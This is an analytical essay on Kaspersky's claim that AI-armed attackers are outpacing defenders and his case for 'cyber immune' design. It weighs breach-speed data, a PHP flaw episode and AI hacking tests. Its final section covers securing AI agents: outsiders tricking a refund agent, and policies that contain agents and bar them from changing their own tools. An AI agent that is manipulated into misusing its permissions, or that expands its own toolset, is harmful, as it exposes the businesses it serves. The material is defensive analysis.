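When a criminal's own agent attacks a business, the business may have only its own defences to stop it, and Kaspersky thinks the usual ones are losing. His argument, from a speech and an interview in Singapore in April 2025, runs:

1. Criminals and defenders both use AI.
2. Criminals work together and adapt faster than defenders do.
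3. Many states no longer cooperate against cybercrime, so criminals feel free to attack anyone, anywhere.
4. So defenders who look for known threats, patch holes and respond to incidents will keep falling behind.
5. So systems must be immune by design.

Nobody disputes the first premise. Kaspersky said his own company used AI in at least six projects, the Deccan Herald reported. The second premise is PTI's paraphrase, and neither PTI article gives evidence for it. The fourth step is close to his own words, since he called the industry's focus on patching and incident response a "dead-end strategy".

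The Week quotes Kaspersky as saying, "There is no more cooperation between many countries." He is right about Russia and the West, but Western countries still work together. In February 2024, British, American and other police seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups. American prosecutors later charged a Russian man with leading it, but police could not arrest him without Russia's help, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

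The first four steps are not enough to support the last. Even if attackers are outpacing detection, cyber-immune systems might be too expensive to build or might miss the same attacks. Such a system could also be worth buying even if defenders were ahead.

### What "ahead" could mean

Attackers could be ahead in speed, cost, the number of attacks that succeed, or the losses they cause. Kaspersky did not say which he meant, and attackers may lead on one measure but not another. For example, a gang might take over a network in a minute but fail against 99 targets out of 100.

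Breakout time, the usual measure of an attacker's speed, is the time from the first foothold to reaching another computer or a more powerful account. The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, cites these figures in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) on his MalwareTech blog. He compares them with the time a business takes to contain an attack after the first alert, which can be days. Attackers are clearly faster, but the same data show that breakout times have fallen steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

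Cost is harder to establish. Hutchins uses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute set Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, against a simulated, undefended company network. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimates that each attempt costs $2,500 to $12,500, which at that success rate is roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. He argues that a gang could hire several people for that money.

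A reply on another security blog, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, objects that this is the wrong price. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only about forty organisations, so criminals could not buy it and would use cheaper models instead. The blogger reports spending 75 cents to match Mythos on two of the software flaws that Anthropic used to show it off. But finding a flaw is only one part of taking over a network, so neither figure is what a real criminal pays.

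Comparing successful attacks would require knowing what share of attempts succeed. Kaspersky's daily count of new malicious files does not distinguish a file his software blocked from one that ruined a company. No count includes break-ins that nobody notices. Losses, such as those Americans report to the FBI, are closer to what people care about, but they can also rise simply because more money moves online.

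Instead of such measurements, Kaspersky's *Improving Resilience* (2025) offers a survey, based on 850 online interviews with IT professionals at companies with at least 500 employees. Only 21% shared Eugene Kaspersky's view that criminals were leading the race, while 41% said security vendors were ahead and 36% thought the lead kept changing. Kaspersky's *Harnessing AI in cyber security* (2026), an article published in August, cited the 21% as a sign of the threat and left out the 41%.

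The survey is weak evidence for either side. The respondents know only about the attacks they noticed, and they were judging protection they are responsible for. Of those surveyed, 94% were satisfied with that protection (Kaspersky, 2025). Two respondents who agree on the facts could also give opposite answers if one was thinking of speed and the other of losses.

Opinions about threats can also change for reasons unrelated to attackers' strength. The World Economic Forum found that the share of respondents naming attackers' growing capabilities as their leading concern about generative AI fell from 47% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while concern about data leaks rose from 22% to 34%.

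### What defenders gain from AI

Machine learning helps defenders most with sorting. Kaspersky's company built its first program for analysing malicious code automatically in 2004, according to Kaspersky's *How 20 years of AI expertise is shaping the future of cybersecurity*. The company named it Auto-woodpecker, after its virus analysts' nickname, "woodpeckers". The program handled routine files and pointed out identical or similar ones, which left the analysts free to work on the rest.

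Alerts need sorting too, because security software raises more of them than a team can read. A model can learn what normal logins look like and flag unusual ones. It can also raise a computer's risk score when several suspicious events happen on it in sequence, so the team looks at that computer first.

The company's best-known figure concerns advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled groups, often working for states, that stay inside a network for a long time. Kaspersky (2024) reported that machine learning had brought a 25% increase in detections of them in the first half of 2024. It named two techniques. A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and lets them vote. The other, TF-IDF, comes from text search and scores a term by

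score = f × log(N / n)

where f is how often the term appears in one record, N is the number of records and n is the number that contain the term. Suppose there are a million records. With logarithms to base 10, a web address that appears in half of them gets a multiplier of 0.3, and one that appears in only ten gets a multiplier of 5. An address that one computer contacts constantly and hardly any other computer contacts will therefore stand out.

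The 25% is hard to interpret because the company gave neither the starting number of detections nor the rate of false alarms. More detections may also mean more attacks. Zawya reported that the company recorded 74% more serious incidents of this kind in 2024 than in 2023 among customers whose networks it monitors. The share of attacks that the software catches is the measure that matters, but no company can calculate it because it can't count the attacks it missed.

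Outside testers can avoid this problem by staging the attacks themselves. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification* (2025) describes a test of Kaspersky's detection product for business computers, which included a check for false alarms. But the test was a pilot and Kaspersky was the first vendor to take part, so there were no rivals' results to compare.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

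Defenders had a more concrete success in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models found two flaws that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did.

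The race between defenders and attackers was close, however. The flaws had existed for years, so criminals with the same models could have found them first. Details leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw such early attempts. On the day the fixes came out, nobody had established how many organisations attackers had broken into.

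Government agencies and media organisations took sites offline as a precaution, so they lost the use of those sites even if nobody had hacked them. Popular AI (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell* that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and test the fixes, and that it may make unpatched servers easier to attack.

This counts against Kaspersky's claim that patching is a dead end. AI can find old flaws faster than people did, and one fix protects every site that installs it. He could fairly reply that millions of sites had been open to attack for years, and that their operators then had to hurry to install the fix.

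### How cyber immunity works

Cyber immunity starts from the assumption that an attacker will take over some part of the system. The company makes an operating system, KasperskyOS, for devices built on this principle. The design takes four steps:

1. The designers decide what the system must never do, even during an attack, and which parts they have to trust to prevent it.
2. They split the software into components and isolate them, so that no component can read or change another's memory.
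3. They write a policy that lists every permitted interaction: which component may send which kind of request to which other component.
4. A small trusted program checks each request against the policy and blocks everything that is not on the list.

Traditional antivirus software instead lets a program run unless it finds something wrong with it, so it has to recognise each new piece of malware or at least its behaviour. The policy does not mention malware. In the PTI interview, Kaspersky said that it "doesn't matter" whether malware is new or disguises itself, because the system stops a component whose behaviour changes. The trusted program has to be small because a mistake in it would defeat the other protections, and people can check a small program far more thoroughly than a large one.

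An industrial gateway, for example, might collect temperature readings from the machines in a factory and pass them to a server on the internet. One component collects the readings and another sends them out. The policy lets the first component pass readings to the second, and lets the second contact one server. It has no entry that lets the second component contact the machines.

If an attacker uses a flaw to take over the sender on an ordinary gateway, they might then gain control of the whole box and order a pump to stop. In this design, the sender's request to contact the pump is not on the list, so the trusted program blocks it. This works even if an AI agent has just rewritten the malware and nobody has seen it before.

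The attacker can still misuse whatever the sender is allowed to do, such as by withholding readings or sending false ones. Engineers who act on a false temperature may shut down a healthy machine. The designers can make readings harder to fake by having the reader sign each one with a secret key that the sender can't reach. The server will then reject altered readings, but a hijacked sender can still withhold them. If the designers had let engineers send commands to the machines over the internet so they could work from home, the attacker could have used that route too.

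Immunity offers much less protection against deception. Suppose an accountant authorised to make payments gets a call in a cloned version of the finance director's voice, as in the frauds that Kaspersky warns about. The accountant logs in, enters the criminal's bank details and approves the transfer. Every component behaves as usual and does what the policy permits. Software could enforce a payment limit or require a second person's approval, but the protection would come from the company's payment rules, and two deceived employees could still send the money. So Kaspersky's remedy doesn't address much of the danger he described in the same speech, when he told people not to trust anyone who calls.

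### The product and the old machines

One objection to Kaspersky's case for cyber immunity is that he sells it. LatestLY reported that, at the fair where he gave the speech, his company announced it was extending KasperskyOS from embedded devices to general-purpose use. The company also promotes the idea with its own research, reporting that 85% of respondents knew the term "cyber immunity" and that 73% of those called it a highly effective strategy. But only 17% of the professionals in *Improving Resilience* believed that systems able to withstand attacks without added security already existed.

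The principles, however, are much older than the product. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended denying access by default, checking every access, giving each program only the rights it needs and keeping the protection mechanism small. A business can follow that advice with other suppliers' software. American businesses would have to use other suppliers, because the US government has banned the sale of Kaspersky's software.

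The AV-Comparatives test does not show how well KasperskyOS follows it, because the test covered a detection product running on Windows. A useful test would give outsiders full control of one component and see whether they could make it do something the policy forbids. They would also need to attack the trusted program itself and check whether customers write policies that are strict enough.

Another difficulty is that few organisations can rebuild their systems from scratch. Factories keep machines for decades, and offices depend on programs written for Windows. Kaspersky conceded part of this in Singapore, where he showed a prototype phone that could make calls, send messages and do little else. He said the design was viable for industrial systems but not yet for mass-market smartphones. Time alone won't remove this limit, because people buy ordinary phones and computers partly to run programs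 that the designers never heard of, and nobody can list in advance every interaction those programs will need.

A factory can protect the connection between its old machines and the internet by installing an immune gateway, without replacing the machines. The gateway won't help if an engineer plugs an infected laptop into the network behind it. The factory therefore still needs patches and detection, which Kaspersky called a dead end.

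### Were attacks always automated?

Hutchins thinks the alarm about AI attacks at "machine speed" is marketing, because attackers automated most of their work long ago. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day, and in 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Attackers still work by hand mainly after a break-in, when they look for passwords and move towards the accounts that control the network. Hutchins thinks a simple script could do most of that, and that gangs haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough.

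He is just as sceptical of using AI to respond faster. If a business takes 30 minutes to contain an attack and the average attacker moves on after 29, the response is still too late even if AI sorts the alert in a millisecond. He would rather remove the opportunity beforehand by keeping stored passwords where malware can't reach them, giving each computer a different administrator password, blocking unnecessary connections between office computers, and automatically cutting off any computer that raises a serious alert.

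The flyingpenguin blog accepts all this advice but not the evidence for it. Hutchins relies on CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses the same report's figure of an 89% increase in attacks by criminals who use AI. His main support for his claim that few attackers have adopted generative AI is his own experience of criminals' systems, which readers can't check. He also leaves out the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and an amateur in Addis Ababa who used AI coding tools to break into at least fourteen companies. Researchers at OALABS published the full logs of the amateur's sessions in June 2026.

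Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case that supports both sides. In May 2026 an attacker used about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against three security products, including Sophos' own, and later deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos notes that the techniques were not new. In November CNews carried Kaspersky researchers' account of automated attacks on educational organisations. Hutchins may still be right that such attacks are rare, since a handful of cases is weak evidence of how often they happen, but some criminals have adopted AI for the stages he says they do by hand.

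Hutchins and Kaspersky recommend much the same thing. Hutchins tells organisations to concentrate on "secure-by-design architecture" and believes they will lose if they only react to attacks. Kaspersky calls for systems that limit the damage in advance. They differ on how much has to change, since most of Hutchins's measures work on the computers a business already owns. They also differ on the reason, but Hutchins's view strengthens Kaspersky's case more than it weakens it, because if automated attacks were already beating reactive defences before generative AI, the case for safer design does not depend on criminals being ahead in AI.

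### Applying immunity to AI agents

CNews reported that on 6 October 2026 Kaspersky presented guidance on applying cyber immunity to AI agents, written mainly for heads of security and IT. Gibson (2026) sets out its principles in *Kaspersky issues guidelines on securing AI agents*. The guidance treats the language model as untrusted and requires a person to confirm anything irreversible, as does the column Eugene Kaspersky published the next month. Under the guidance, businesses should also keep the trusted part small, isolate agents from one another and block every action the policy does not allow.

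The policy covers the details of a request as well as the choice of tool. For example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds needs access to payments, but a policy could let it refund no more than the customer paid, and only to the card the customer used. An outsider who tricked the agent could then get an undeserved refund on a real order, but could not send the company's money to another account. The guidance also prohibits an agent from changing its own supply chain, for example by installing new tools that might bring in malware.

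These limits suit a refund agent because its job is narrow. Like a smartphone designer, a business that wants an agent to handle whatever comes up cannot list every permitted action in advance. If the list is too short, the agent keeps stopping to ask, and people may start approving its requests without reading them. A list that is too long gives an attacker who manipulates the agent more actions to misuse.

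The company does not expect secure design alone to be enough. Tushkanov, of its AI research centre, recommends adding several layers of protection to a secure architecture, including software that detects attacks on individual computers and collects alerts from across the network. This advice is more cautious than Eugene Kaspersky's speech in Singapore and fits the evidence better, because an attacker can still misuse whatever a well-designed security policy permits.
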